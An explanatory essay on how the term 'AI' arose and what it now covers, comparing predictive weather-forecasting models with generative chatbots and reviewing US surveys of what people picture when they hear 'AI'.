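# What counts as "AI", and how the answer shapes public attitudes

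## What does the label "AI" cover, and how did it come to cover so much?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a label for computer systems that do tasks people associate with human intelligence, and for the research field that builds them. The label has no agreed definition. Journalists, companies and governments use it for models whose predictions can be checked against later measurements, such as one that uses rainfall and river levels to estimate whether a town will flood. They also use it for chatbots that write job applications or draw pictures on request. Someone who says that "AI" is useful or dangerous may have either kind of system in mind.

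Narrower terms help to distinguish these systems. Machine learning means methods by which a program fits its behaviour to data instead of following rules that someone wrote. An early commercial example is the equipment that read handwritten digits on bank cheques in the 1990s. Researchers at Bell Labs trained the underlying system on samples of handwriting, so nobody had to write rules for recognising each digit, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). A predictive model estimates an unknown fact or a future event, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Generative AI means systems that produce new text, images, sound or video, such as a program that turns a typed description into a picture. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a model trained on very large amounts of text to predict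 what comes next.

"Machine learning" describes a technique, whereas "predictive" and "generative" describe what people use a system for. "AI" is a label that people can add or remove without changing the program.

The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, uses nearly the whole range of technologies that the label "AI" can cover. Its physics-based forecasts come from computers that solve equations of the atmosphere (numerical weather prediction). Machine-learning models, which find patterns in past weather, have begun to compete with these forecasts. According to Government Transformation's *Case study*, a trade-press article on AI at the agency, some beat physics-based models on a subset of measures for the first time at Christmas 2022. The agency has also tested generative AI, spending four weeks with Amazon engineers building a system to write the Shipping Forecast, the long-running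 bulletin for sailors. One version turned the weather data into a video, from which a model that handles both images and text wrote the report. Another used rules written by software engineers to turn the numbers into simple phrases, and a large language model to turn the phrases into a readable bulletin. The system took under five minutes and was 52% to 62% accurate, while an expert meteorologist takes a few hours to a day. An official who said the Met Office "uses AI" could mean any of this work.

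### The name and its inventor

The term "artificial intelligence" dates from August 1955, when John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of research at Dartmouth. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. It listed seven aspects of the problem: how to write programs that make full use of a computer, how to get a computer to use language, how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts, how to measure the size of a calculation, how a machine might improve itself, how it might form abstractions from what it senses, and whether guided randomness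 separates creative thinking from merely competent thinking.

These problems have little in common technically. Measuring the size of a calculation is a branch of mathematics, while the artificial neurons were an imitation of biology. *John McCarthy* (2024), the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of his life, reproduces the working definition that united them: the task was to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. This definition doesn't specify a method or a use. Any program qualifies if it does something an observer would call intelligent in a person, so what the label covers depends on the observer.

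McCarthy explained his choice of words several times, always decades later. He gave the plainest explanation in an interview, the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). He recalled that he wanted people to come and work on the subject for a summer, and "I had to call it something". He vaguely felt that he had heard the phrase before, but he could never trace it.

McCarthy had been more forthcoming twenty years earlier in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a short recollection. In the early 1950s he and Shannon had put together a volume of papers, which they called *Automata Studies* because Shannon feared that a bolder title would seem arrogant. Many of the papers that arrived struck McCarthy as pedestrian, so when he named the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". He gave another motive in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*,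 a collection of essays on the field by philosophers and social scientists. He had invented the term, he wrote, partly to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, whose leading figure was the mathematician Norbert Wiener. McCarthy thought the field's concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him.

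The linguist Emily Bender, who would rather people named the particular technology they mean, takes a harsher view of the same history. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) calls the phrase a marketing term from its first use. In her account, McCarthy and his co-authors needed a name that would cover their diverse problems, appeal to the funding agency and set them apart from Wiener's circle. McCarthy's words support the part about Wiener, and the remark about the flag shows that he chose the name for its effect. The evidence about the funder is weaker. In his recollections, McCarthy focuses on the researchers he hoped to steer towards the subject and says nothing about the name's appeal to the foundation, which granted $7,500 of the $15,000 he asked for. He advised historians interested in the foundation's reasons for the grant to ask whether anyone there had written a memorandum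 at the time.

The name helped to sell the field, but it also gave researchers with different methods a reason to meet. By McCarthy's account, the summer produced no real joint work, because most participants came for short stays and carried on with their existing research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had one of the few working programs, kept calling their research "complex information processing" for some years. Yet McCarthy credited the project with naming the subject, and he remembered that when he and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958, they met with enthusiasm rather than blank stares. An essay in *Artificial Intelligence*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus*, criticises the field's early exaggerations but also credits the name with helping to create a self-conscious community of researchers.

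### The AI effect

If AI is whatever people would call intelligent, what counts as AI changes when they change their minds. The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a technique AI once it works and is familiar. The computer scientist Larry Tesler formulated a version of it around 1970, and people have misquoted it ever since as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". In *CV*, a page of his own adages, Tesler says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His remark was about how people see themselves rather than about a research field. He meant that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

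*AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of how researchers test their systems, offers an explanation that has less to do with pride. Researchers pick a task that seems to demand intelligence, and then someone builds a specialised system that solves it without intelligence, so people stop regarding it as an AI problem. On this view, dropping the label can be a reasonable correction.

Chess fits both explanations. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, in a six-game match. IBM's web pages for the event hardly mentioned artificial intelligence, and the company answered no to the question of whether Deep Blue used it. According to IBM's current history page, *Deep Blue*, the machine relied on brute force computing power, with 32 processors calculating in parallel. Haigh observes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025)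 that the techniques that mastered chess had little relevance to other tasks. But IBM's history page now places the match at the start of a future in which supercomputers and artificial intelligence could simulate human thinking. IBM also presented Watson, the machine that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as AI from the outset. Watson searched a store of documents for phrases statistically similar to the clue, which is arguably no closer to human thought than searching chess positions. The AI label had become more fashionable by then, so IBM's denial in 1997 is not purely an example of the AI effect.

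Speech recognition is a stranger example, because people disagreed about the label before the technique worked. In the 1970s ARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a speech programme that it classed as artificial intelligence. In the same decade a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek trained a statistical model on a huge collection of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from IBM's antitrust cases, and used it to guess which word was likely to follow which. Haigh notes that nobody at IBM thought of this as AI. McCarthy remembered the company as "intolerant" of AI from 1959 until about 1983, which may be why Jelinek's group didn't use the term. By 1984 the group's system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, though a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Dictation software for home computers followed in the 1990s, and in 2011 Apple used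 the same basic approach in Siri, the iPhone's assistant.

### The years without the word

From the 1960s to the 1980s, most people who said "AI" meant symbolic AI, programs that reason with facts and rules written by humans. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting numerical weights between simple units loosely modelled on brain cells, had been on the Dartmouth list, but by the 1980s they had vanished from AI textbooks. Commercial hopes in that decade rested on expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists. When sales slumped, start-ups lost their funding and corporate teams found that calling their work "AI" no longer got them resources. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999.

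Researchers call such a slump an AI winter, and accounts differ on how many there were. Bender describes earlier funding cuts in the United States, after a critical 1966 report, and in Britain, after another in 1973. In an earlier column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that there was no winter in the 1970s, because the research community grew steadily through that decade, and that the real one was the two-decade slump after the expert systems failed to sell.

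Much of the work continued under other names. Companies that had sold rule-based decision software as "expert systems" sold the same basic idea in the 1990s as "business logic". Neural-network researchers described their work as machine learning, deep learning (networks with many layers) or big data, and the stigma attached to AI was not their only reason. Specialists in symbolic methods dominated the established AI societies, and the neural-network community was more comfortable at its own conference, which by the 2010s had far outgrown the main American AI meeting. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the leading European AI conference, invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few accepted. In slides for a 2023 talk, Haigh concludes that people, institutions and sources of funding had more to do with whether work was called AI than its technical content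 did.

### Deep learning and the chatbots

Neural networks brought the term "AI" back into use, although most of the people working on them had not been calling them AI. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, AlexNet, in an image-recognition contest. It greatly outperformed every rival, including programs that specialists had refined for years. Large technology companies began to spend billions of dollars on similar systems, and by about 2020 the people building them were calling them AI.

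Haigh finds this odd because the computer industry normally gives old ideas new names to make them exciting, but here it gave new technology a name from the 1950s with a record of disappointment. He attributes the choice to popular culture: "machine learning" sounds technical and unfamiliar, while nearly everyone knows artificial intelligence from films and novels. Bender makes a related argument, that scientists who speak of thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. Both are interpretations, and neither author quotes anyone who made the switch for that reason. The timing supports their view, though, since neural networks had already succeeded under the name "machine learning" before they were renamed.

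OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its executives had thought of it as a low-key research preview, a conversational front end for a language model the firm already had. Its instant popularity led OpenAI and competitors such as Google to put chatbots at the centre of their plans, and it quickly changed how people used the term "AI". Haigh writes that when somebody at his university mentions artificial intelligence, they are almost certainly talking about generative AI, while other uses of neural networks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, now get less attention. He also quotes the AI researcher Wooldridge's earlier verdict on internet chatbots, most of which then ran on canned scripts: "Chatbots of this kind are not AI." Chatbots are now many people's main example of AI. Machine-learning weather models first outperformed physics-based ones within weeks of ChatGPT's release,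 but far fewer people noticed.

People still use "AI" in its older senses. Bender's list of what people currently call AI includes systems that predict protein shapes, play chess and Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces, generate text or images, and supposedly tell from a face whether someone is a criminal. Bender objects that using one word for all of these suggests a single flexible technology, when they are separate systems built for separate purposes. That is plainly right about a protein model and a face matcher, but it is less true than it used to be of translation, transcription and image description, since one chatbot can now do all three.

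The label now also covers technology older than the current boom. Government Transformation reports that much of what the Met Office has used for many years "could now be classed as AI", although nobody described it that way at first. The article does not identify the technologies, and a passing remark in a trade magazine is weak evidence. But it describes the AI effect in reverse. Tools that had long been routine, and whose forecasts had not changed, came to be called AI because the term had become popular.

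## Is there a technical line between predictive and generative systems?

Popular descriptions call flood and storm models predictive, and chatbots and image generators generative. Those words describe what the systems are used for. To help answer whether the systems also work differently inside, this section traces four of them from input to output: a hail classifier, a learned model of the global weather, a model that produces many possible weather futures, and the language model behind a chatbot.

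### From a hail forecast to a chatbot

A hail classifier turns measurements of the air into a probability of hail. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part I* (Chase, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the simplest methods, logistic regression, which meteorologists were already using in 1997 to forecast hail larger than 1.9 cm. The program multiplies each input, such as the strength of a storm's updraft, by a weight and adds up the results. It then converts the sum, s, to a number between 0 and 1 using the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A sum of −0.85, for example, becomes about 0.30, or a 30% chance of hail. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit a record of past storms as closely as possible.

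Newer classifiers have more inputs and more elaborate arithmetic. In *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance*, Flora, Varga and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of large hail, damaging wind or a tornado within 36 km of a given point, two to six hours ahead. Their inputs came mostly from a physics-based forecast of individual thunderstorms, which they reduced to 175 numbers for each point on the map. Their most successful version used decision trees, which are flow charts that an algorithm builds from data, with each tree correcting errors left by the trees before it. They trained it on 75 days of forecasts and storm reports and tested it on another 33. Although this classifier is more complex, its output is still a single number, the estimated chance of severe weather near a point.

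A learned global weather model has a far larger output, a complete state of the atmosphere. GraphCast, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, takes two snapshots of the world's weather, one current and one from six hours earlier, and computes the snapshot six hours ahead. Each snapshot covers the globe with about a million points and holds 227 quantities for each, including temperature, wind and humidity at many heights, for a total of more than 235 million numbers (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). The program then uses its own output as the newest snapshot and repeats the calculation, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast. GraphCast's developers did not write the equations of the atmosphere into it, but adjusted its 36.7 million parameters until its outputs came close to the weather of 1979 to 2017, as reconstructed in the ERA5 archive.

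That archive comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, which has since built a similar model of its own. *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes this model, which also moves forward in six-hour steps. Its core is a transformer, the kind of neural network that chatbots run on. ECMWF has used AIFS in its regular service since February 2025, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a study of weather data for renewable energy in the Alps. Neither model has entirely replaced physics-based forecasting, because both start their real forecasts from a snapshot produced by a physics-based system, which combines the latest observations with a simulation of the atmosphere.

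GraphCast and the original AIFS each produce a single, slightly unrealistic forecast because their developers trained them to minimise the average squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns. A forecast that puts it in the wrong town is penalised twice, for predicting a storm where none came and for missing the one that did. The forecast with the lowest expected error is a half-strength storm over both towns, even though that won't happen. The Royal Statistical Society's explainer on AI forecasting, *CCTF publish new explainer* (2025), calls this the double-penalty effect. It makes forecast maps blurrier the further ahead they go.

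Google DeepMind's GenCast avoids the blur by producing many separate futures. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. These generators turn random noise into a picture by refining it in stages. GenCast refines random noise, guided by the last two snapshots, into a plausible state of the atmosphere twelve hours later. Thirty such steps make a 15-day forecast. Different starting noise produces a different future, so forecasters can calculate probabilities by counting. If 15 out of 50 futures put a cyclone in a certain place, the forecast probability is 30%.

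Before a language model runs, software divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. After "Large hail is likely this", the token "afternoon" might get a high probability and "piano" almost none. The chatbot's software usually picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times to produce an essay.

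### One notation for three systems

Price and colleagues write GenCast's task as p(next state | last two states), which means the probability of each possible next state, given the last two. The probability of a whole forecast is then the product of the probabilities of its steps. The general form, p(next state | states so far), covers the other systems as well:

- GraphCast computes one next state, close to the average of p(next state | last two states). So does the original AIFS.
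- GenCast draws a random next state from p(next state | last two states).
- A language model computes p(next token | all tokens so far), up to a limit on length, and the chatbot's software draws a token from it.

Each program then adds the result to the states so far and repeats the process. In this sense a language model is a predictive model, trained to estimate what comes next, and GenCast is a generative one. GenCast's developers, Price and colleagues, place diffusion models "under the umbrella of" generative AI and present their forecasts as a demonstration of what generative AI methods can do. Other weather models also produce sets of possible futures. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) uses GenCast as the baseline for one of them, a newer Google model called FGN. Since July 2025, ECMWF has run a version of AIFS that produces 51 possible futures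 at a time.

A predictive system can even be built from a trained generative one. *A Spatial-temporal Deep Probabilistic Diffusion Model for Reliable Hail Nowcasting* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SteamCast, which predicts radar images of hailstorms over Yan'an, a Chinese city whose apple growers lose crops to hail. The researchers started with the trained parameters of Stable Diffusion v1.5, a public program that makes pictures from typed descriptions. They replaced the typed description with recent radar images and trained the model further on two years of local radar data. SteamCast produces the next half hour of radar images in six-minute steps. It scored 0.18 on a measure designed for rare events, against 0.10 for the best of three rival networks. The experiment shows that people can turn a consumer image generator into a hail forecasting tool with fairly modest changes. It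 doesn't show that the earlier training on pictures helped, because the researchers didn't report a version trained from scratch.

The analogy between weather and text is imperfect. A state of the atmosphere is an enormous set of continuous numbers, and nobody could list every possible state with its probability, so GenCast can only supply samples. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so at each step it gives a probability for every possible next token. Each step is therefore more like the hail classifier than GenCast, except that it has many thousands of possible answers instead of two.

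The probabilities also refer to different things. GenCast's are about the weather over the next twelve hours, which doesn't depend on the forecast and which instruments will record. A language model's predictions can also be checked during training, because the existing document already contains the next token. But when a chatbot writes a new essay, there is no existing document to compare it with. Developers also train chatbots further on people's ratings of their answers, after which the probabilities favour continuations that people have tended to like, rather than estimating how an ordinary text would continue.

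These differences are real, but they don't divide generative techniques from predictive ones. In the technical sense, a generative model produces new samples resembling its training data, and forecasters use such models. GenCast is generative in this sense but not in the everyday sense, which depends on what people use a system for. Technique alone therefore can't separate scientific models from consumer tools.

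The phrase "traditional AI" doesn't separate predictive from generative systems either. McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate*, use it for statistical methods such as linear regression and clustering, which environmental scientists have used for decades. By that definition, a simple hail classifier is traditional AI, while GraphCast and AIFS, which forecast the weather with deep neural networks, fall in the same category as chatbots.

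### Tasks, data, cost, users and checks

If technique doesn't draw the line, other features might. The table compares the four kinds of system on the most likely candidates.

| | Hail classifier | GraphCast and AIFS | GenCast | A chatbot's language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | One question about severe weather | Global weather; newer AIFS versions add waves and sea ice | Global weather, with its uncertainty | Almost anything people can put into words |
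| Training data | Storm forecasts and storm reports from 75 days | About 40 years of reconstructed weather | 40 years of reconstructed weather | Very large amounts of text that people wrote |
| Computing cost | Low | Training takes weeks on dozens of chips; a forecast takes minutes or less | About 8 minutes for one 15-day future | Far higher for the largest models |
| Main users | Forecasters | Weather services, and the public through them | Weather services and researchers | The public, directly |
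| Can an outcome check the output? | Yes, storm reports | Yes, later observations | Yes, for a set of futures | Not for an essay; yes for some other tasks |

Predictive and generative systems seem to differ most clearly in their range of tasks, but this is a difference between narrow and broad systems. A hail classifier can't forecast frost or write a letter, while a chatbot can attempt both. Weather models are becoming broader. Lam and colleagues used GraphCast's output to track tropical cyclones, although they had never trained it for that purpose. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) extends AIFS to ocean waves, sea ice and the surface ocean. These tasks all still concern the physical state of the Earth, so a chatbot's range remains much wider. But a developer can also make a narrow language model, for instance one that only translates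 weather warnings.

Language models learn from books, articles and web pages, whose authors may object, whereas ERA5 is a reconstruction of temperatures, winds and pressures, which have no authors. This difference in training data matters in arguments about consent and copyright. It holds for the four systems in the table but not for every forecasting system, because some forecasters now train models on records taken from newspapers.

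The largest language models take far more computing power than anything else in the table. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 4,700 times as many as GraphCast. ECMWF trained AIFS in about a week on 64 graphics processors, and a ten-day forecast then takes two and a half minutes on one of them. But the computing power a model needs depends more on its size than on whether it is generative. Shi and colleagues adapted their image generator on two graphics cards, and some language models are small enough to run on a phone. Diffusion does add computation, since GenCast runs its network many times for each forecast step, while a single-future model of the same design runs it once. Even so, RSS cites estimates that AIFS, once trained, uses roughly a thousandth of the energy of conventional forecasting.

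Who uses a system depends on how an organisation offers it. Most people never use the weather models GraphCast or AIFS directly. They see a rain symbol in an app after meteorologists and software have processed the output of several models. Chatbot users type their own questions and get the model's text back with nobody in between. But a weather agency could offer its forecasts through a chatbot, and a hospital can restrict a language model to its own staff. Either change would give the same program different users without changing how it works.

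The remaining question is whether we can check a system's output against an outcome. For yes-or-no events, forecasters often use the Brier score, which *A new paradigm for medium-range severe weather forecasts* (2022) defines as the mean squared error between probability forecasts and events. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. For a forecast of a 30% chance of hail, the score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if hail falls and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't.

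One score of 0.49 doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since hail should follow a 30% forecast about three times in ten. The method is more useful over many forecasts. If a model gives hail a 30% chance on 100 occasions and hail falls on 30 of them, its average score is 0.21. The average would have been 0.25 if it had forecast 50% every time, and 0.30 if it had ruled hail out every time. The forecaster therefore gets the best score by stating the true frequency. Meteorologists can also compare the average with the score they would get by always forecasting the long-run frequency of hail, to see whether the model improves on past records alone.

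Unlike a forecast, a chatbot's essay about hail can't be judged by a single check against a later event. An editor can look up its facts, a teacher can grade its argument and readers can say whether they enjoyed it, but these measures may give different results.

The contrast holds between a forecast and an essay, but not between weather models and language models in general. Anyone who asks a chatbot for the probability of hail tomorrow can give the answer a Brier score, and if a language model writes a program, a user can run it on test cases. Checks on weather forecasts also have gaps. Flora and colleagues counted severe weather from reports, and a hailstorm over empty fields may go unreported. This difference seems the most useful one in the table for deciding how far to rely on a particular output, but it depends on the task rather than the technology.

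### Systems on both sides of the line

Some systems already in use don't fit on either side. The US National Weather Service uses language models to translate its forecasts and warnings, which bilingual forecasters used to do by hand on top of their normal work. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman et al., 2025) describes how the agency and LILT, a translation company, adapted a model to weather language, beginning with hurricane bulletins that forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, had already translated. In the pilot, the model drafted each Spanish sentence, a forecaster corrected it, and the system stored the approved version for reuse. By 2023, translating a tropical cyclone advisory took five to seven minutes, down from 45 minutes to an hour.

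Some of the corrections were about dialect. The San Juan forecasters had always called a thunderstorm a "tronada", but Cuban and Mexican colleagues didn't recognise the word, so the national version uses "tormenta eléctrica" or "tormenta". The model's output can't be verified by waiting for the storm, because a hurricane that arrives on time confirms the forecast but doesn't show whether Spanish speakers understood the warning.

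The NWS has therefore had to combine several methods to check its translations. LILT's own accuracy score measures how well the model's predicted words match a human translator's edits, so it can't be calculated for urgent warnings that go out without a translator. For those, the agency has a separate model translate the text back into English. It then compares the result with the original, mainly using BLEU, which counts overlapping sequences of words, and COMET, which uses a neural network to estimate similarity of meaning.

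Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues use the phrase "Tropical Weather Outlook" to show how BLEU and COMET, two automatic measures of translation quality, can conflict. The Spanish machine translation was identical to the human one, while the French machine translation differed from its human counterpart. By the agency's benchmarks, both machine translations scored as bad on BLEU and good on COMET, and the French scored higher than the Spanish on COMET. The researchers caution that BLEU is unreliable for such short phrases. The agency also asks bilingual reviewers to look at the results and has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on its translation website.

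About a quarter of NWS forecast offices were taking part in the programme in December 2025, with translations in five languages, according to GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors. The auditors also found that the agency had set no measurable performance goals for the project. The University of Illinois reported that the National Hurricane Center has officially issued AI-translated Spanish advisories since the 2025 hurricane season. The translation system is generative AI in both technique and use, because it is a language model that produces new text. But its purpose is to warn people about dangerous weather, which is the purpose people usually have in mind when they praise predictive AI.

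Google's flash-flood forecasts mix predictive and generative systems more thoroughly. Models of river floods learn from water-level gauges, but a flash flood can fill a city street far from any gauge, and one of the main international disaster databases has only about 10,000 entries. Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen (2026), in *Introducing Groundsource*, compiled a larger record from news articles in 80 languages. They translated the articles into English and had Gemini, Google's large language model, extract the floods. Gemini had to distinguish reports of real floods from articles about warnings or policy meetings, work out which date "last Tuesday" referred to, and identify the neighbourhood or street. This produced 2.6 million records from more than 150 countries. When Google staff checked a sample by hand, 60% of the records had both the right place and the right time, and 82% were close enough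 to be useful, for example within a day of the flood's peak.

Those records then served as training data for a predictive model. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes a neural network for sequential data that estimates whether a flash flood is likely in an area within 24 hours. Its inputs include recent rainfall, the local terrain, how built-up the area is, a physics-based forecast from ECMWF and a machine-learning forecast from Google DeepMind. One flood warning thus depends on a classifier, a learned global weather model, a physics-based forecast and a large language model. Someone who approves of AI for flood warnings but rejects large language models would have trouble deciding whether to approve of this system.

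The language model also affects how Google can check the warnings. Zlydenko and Cohen counted a warning as correct if Groundsource contained a matching flood. If no newspaper covered the flood, or Gemini missed the article, they counted a correct warning as a false alarm. They audited a random sample of 100 alerts per continent and found that many of the apparent false alarms had been real floods. To estimate how many serious floods the forecasting model catches, they used the smaller international database, which doesn't depend on Gemini but has too few entries to give a reliable figure for many African countries.

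## What do people have in mind when they hear "AI"?

A flood warning may draw on several kinds of model, but few people who see it know which ones, so their opinion of "AI" has to rest on whatever examples the word brings to mind. Researchers have tried to find these examples by asking people to define AI, name a type of it, compare it with something else, or say which AI products they use. The answers depend a good deal on the question.

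### The first example that comes to mind

Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI and large language models (6%). Only 1% mentioned medicine, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned driverless cars. Pew sorted the answers into 20 named categories, none of which is for weather, climate or science.

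Weather forecasts probably didn't come up often, because Pew's coders made no category for them, yet made separate ones even for driverless cars and AI agents, which hardly anyone mentioned. Some people may still have thought of forecasts, since Pew put 16% of answers under "Other" and 8% of people gave no answer.

*What do Americans think AI is?*, Pew's report on the results (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), includes people who named a particular brand in the chatbot category, and mentions of films such as *The Terminator* in the robot category. Answers about chatbots, images and videos, and generative AI add up to 42%, so fewer than half of Americans clearly named a generative system first. The other answers are scattered, and some are hard to classify. The 3% who said "search engines" might have meant the ranking of results or the AI-written summary above them, which 60% of people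 in the same survey said they read. Another 4% said they disliked AI instead of naming a technology.

Pew's other questions probably didn't prompt people to think of chatbots. This question comes second in the published list, after one about how much people had heard about AI and before any that mention ChatGPT. Chatbots are also easy to name. In the same survey, 87% of adults had heard at least a little about them and 49% used them. Weather models such as GraphCast are much less well known, and even people who rely on their forecasts every day would have trouble naming one.

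### Definitions and metaphors

People asked to define AI describe something broader. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 US adults how they would describe artificial intelligence to a friend. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. Software then sorted the descriptions by meaning into four groups, which the researchers named.

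In the largest group, "predictive system", 132 people (40%) described a tool that analyzes large amounts of information to find patterns and make predictions. Another 81 described a human-like companion, 76 a disruptive force that would change jobs and society, and 41 an assistant that saves time.

This finding need not conflict with Pew's, because the two questions call for different kinds of answer. People asked for the first example that comes to mind tend to name something familiar, while people asked for a definition look for what all the examples have in common. Someone asked for the first bird that comes to mind may say "robin", but probably wouldn't define a bird as something small with a red breast. Similarly, someone could name ChatGPT to Pew and tell a friend that AI is a machine that finds patterns in data.

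The researchers' name for the largest group can also mislead, because the 132 people in it weren't necessarily thinking of systems that predict storms or loan repayments. The description also fits a chatbot's language model, which processes large amounts of information and predicts the next token. Across all the definitions, verbs for generating things appeared 130 times and verbs for identifying things appeared 60 times, which suggests that many people had generative systems at least partly in mind.

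But most people don't seem to know that chatbots work by prediction. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post, reanalyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. In that survey, 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 28% chose the correct account of how they answer, which is that the program guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct. So the people who told Moreira and colleagues that AI makes predictions were probably thinking of data analysis in general rather than how a chatbot produces a sentence.

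The idea of AI as something that looks up answers also appears in a much larger collection of metaphors. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month on Prolific for the best metaphor for how AI works, and gathered 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common comparisons were with a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared AI to a thief.

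Nearly a third of the answers compare AI to something people consult or ask for help (a search engine, assistant, library, genie, teacher or friend). The tool metaphor fits both a chatbot and a hail classifier, but these metaphors fit a chatbot far better because a hail classifier can't answer a follow-up question.

The metaphors became more human-like during the study. People compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. Cheng and colleagues measured this change by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". For example, "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is much more likely than "It is a teacher". By this measure, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. The metaphors also became 41% warmer, meaning closer to words for friendliness and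 kindness, while their association with competence fell by 8%.

Chatbots were spreading quickly in those months, so people may have started to picture a different system when they read "AI", rather than changed their minds about any particular one. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. These are correlations, and a person who already distrusts AI may choose "thief" for that reason.

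What people think of also depends on whether they are considering AI's benefits or its dangers. In June 2025 Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults to rate AI's benefits and risks for society, and asked some of them to explain their ratings. Among those asked to explain a high rating for benefits, 41% said that AI makes people more efficient, 13% mentioned health, medicine or scientific research, and 20% gave no answer. Among those asked to explain a high rating for risk, the most common reason was that AI weakens human abilities and connections (27%), while 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, including deepfakes, 17% mentioned a loss of human control, and 16% gave no answer.

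In 2026, only 1% of Americans thought of medicine first when they heard "AI", but people mention it much more readily when they explain what is good about AI. Moreira and colleagues similarly found that medicine was the most common subject when people described hopes for better social services. Weather forecasting doesn't appear among Pew's categories of reasons, although most people accepted a role for AI in it when Pew asked about it specifically in the same survey.

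### AI that people don't notice

Forecasts may be missing from these answers partly because people don't think of them as AI. Gallup and Telescope, an organisation that invests in technology projects, surveyed 3,975 US adults in November and December 2024 (Gallup, 2025). Only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, but 99% had used at least one of six common products that Gallup counted as AI-enabled. Nearly two-thirds had therefore used such a product without recognising it as AI.

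*Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* (Jones, 2025), published by the news site Semafor, reported that most people knew that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa use AI, but fewer knew that weather apps, maps and streaming services do too. A voice assistant answers when someone speaks to it, much as a computer does in a film, while users don't see the software behind a rain forecast or a list of suggested programmes.

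Samsung, which has an interest in showing that its customers already use AI, found a similar gap in a survey of 2,000 adults. According to PhoneArena, a technology news site, 90% of Americans used AI features on their phones but only 38% realised it. Half of the respondents said they didn't use AI on their phones. When Samsung showed these people a list of specific tools, 84% said they used them every day. Weather alerts were among the features people most often used without thinking of them as AI.

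People seem to be partly aware of this gap. In a spring 2025 poll of 30 countries, 66% of Americans said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 44% said they knew which types of products and services use it (Ipsos, 2025).

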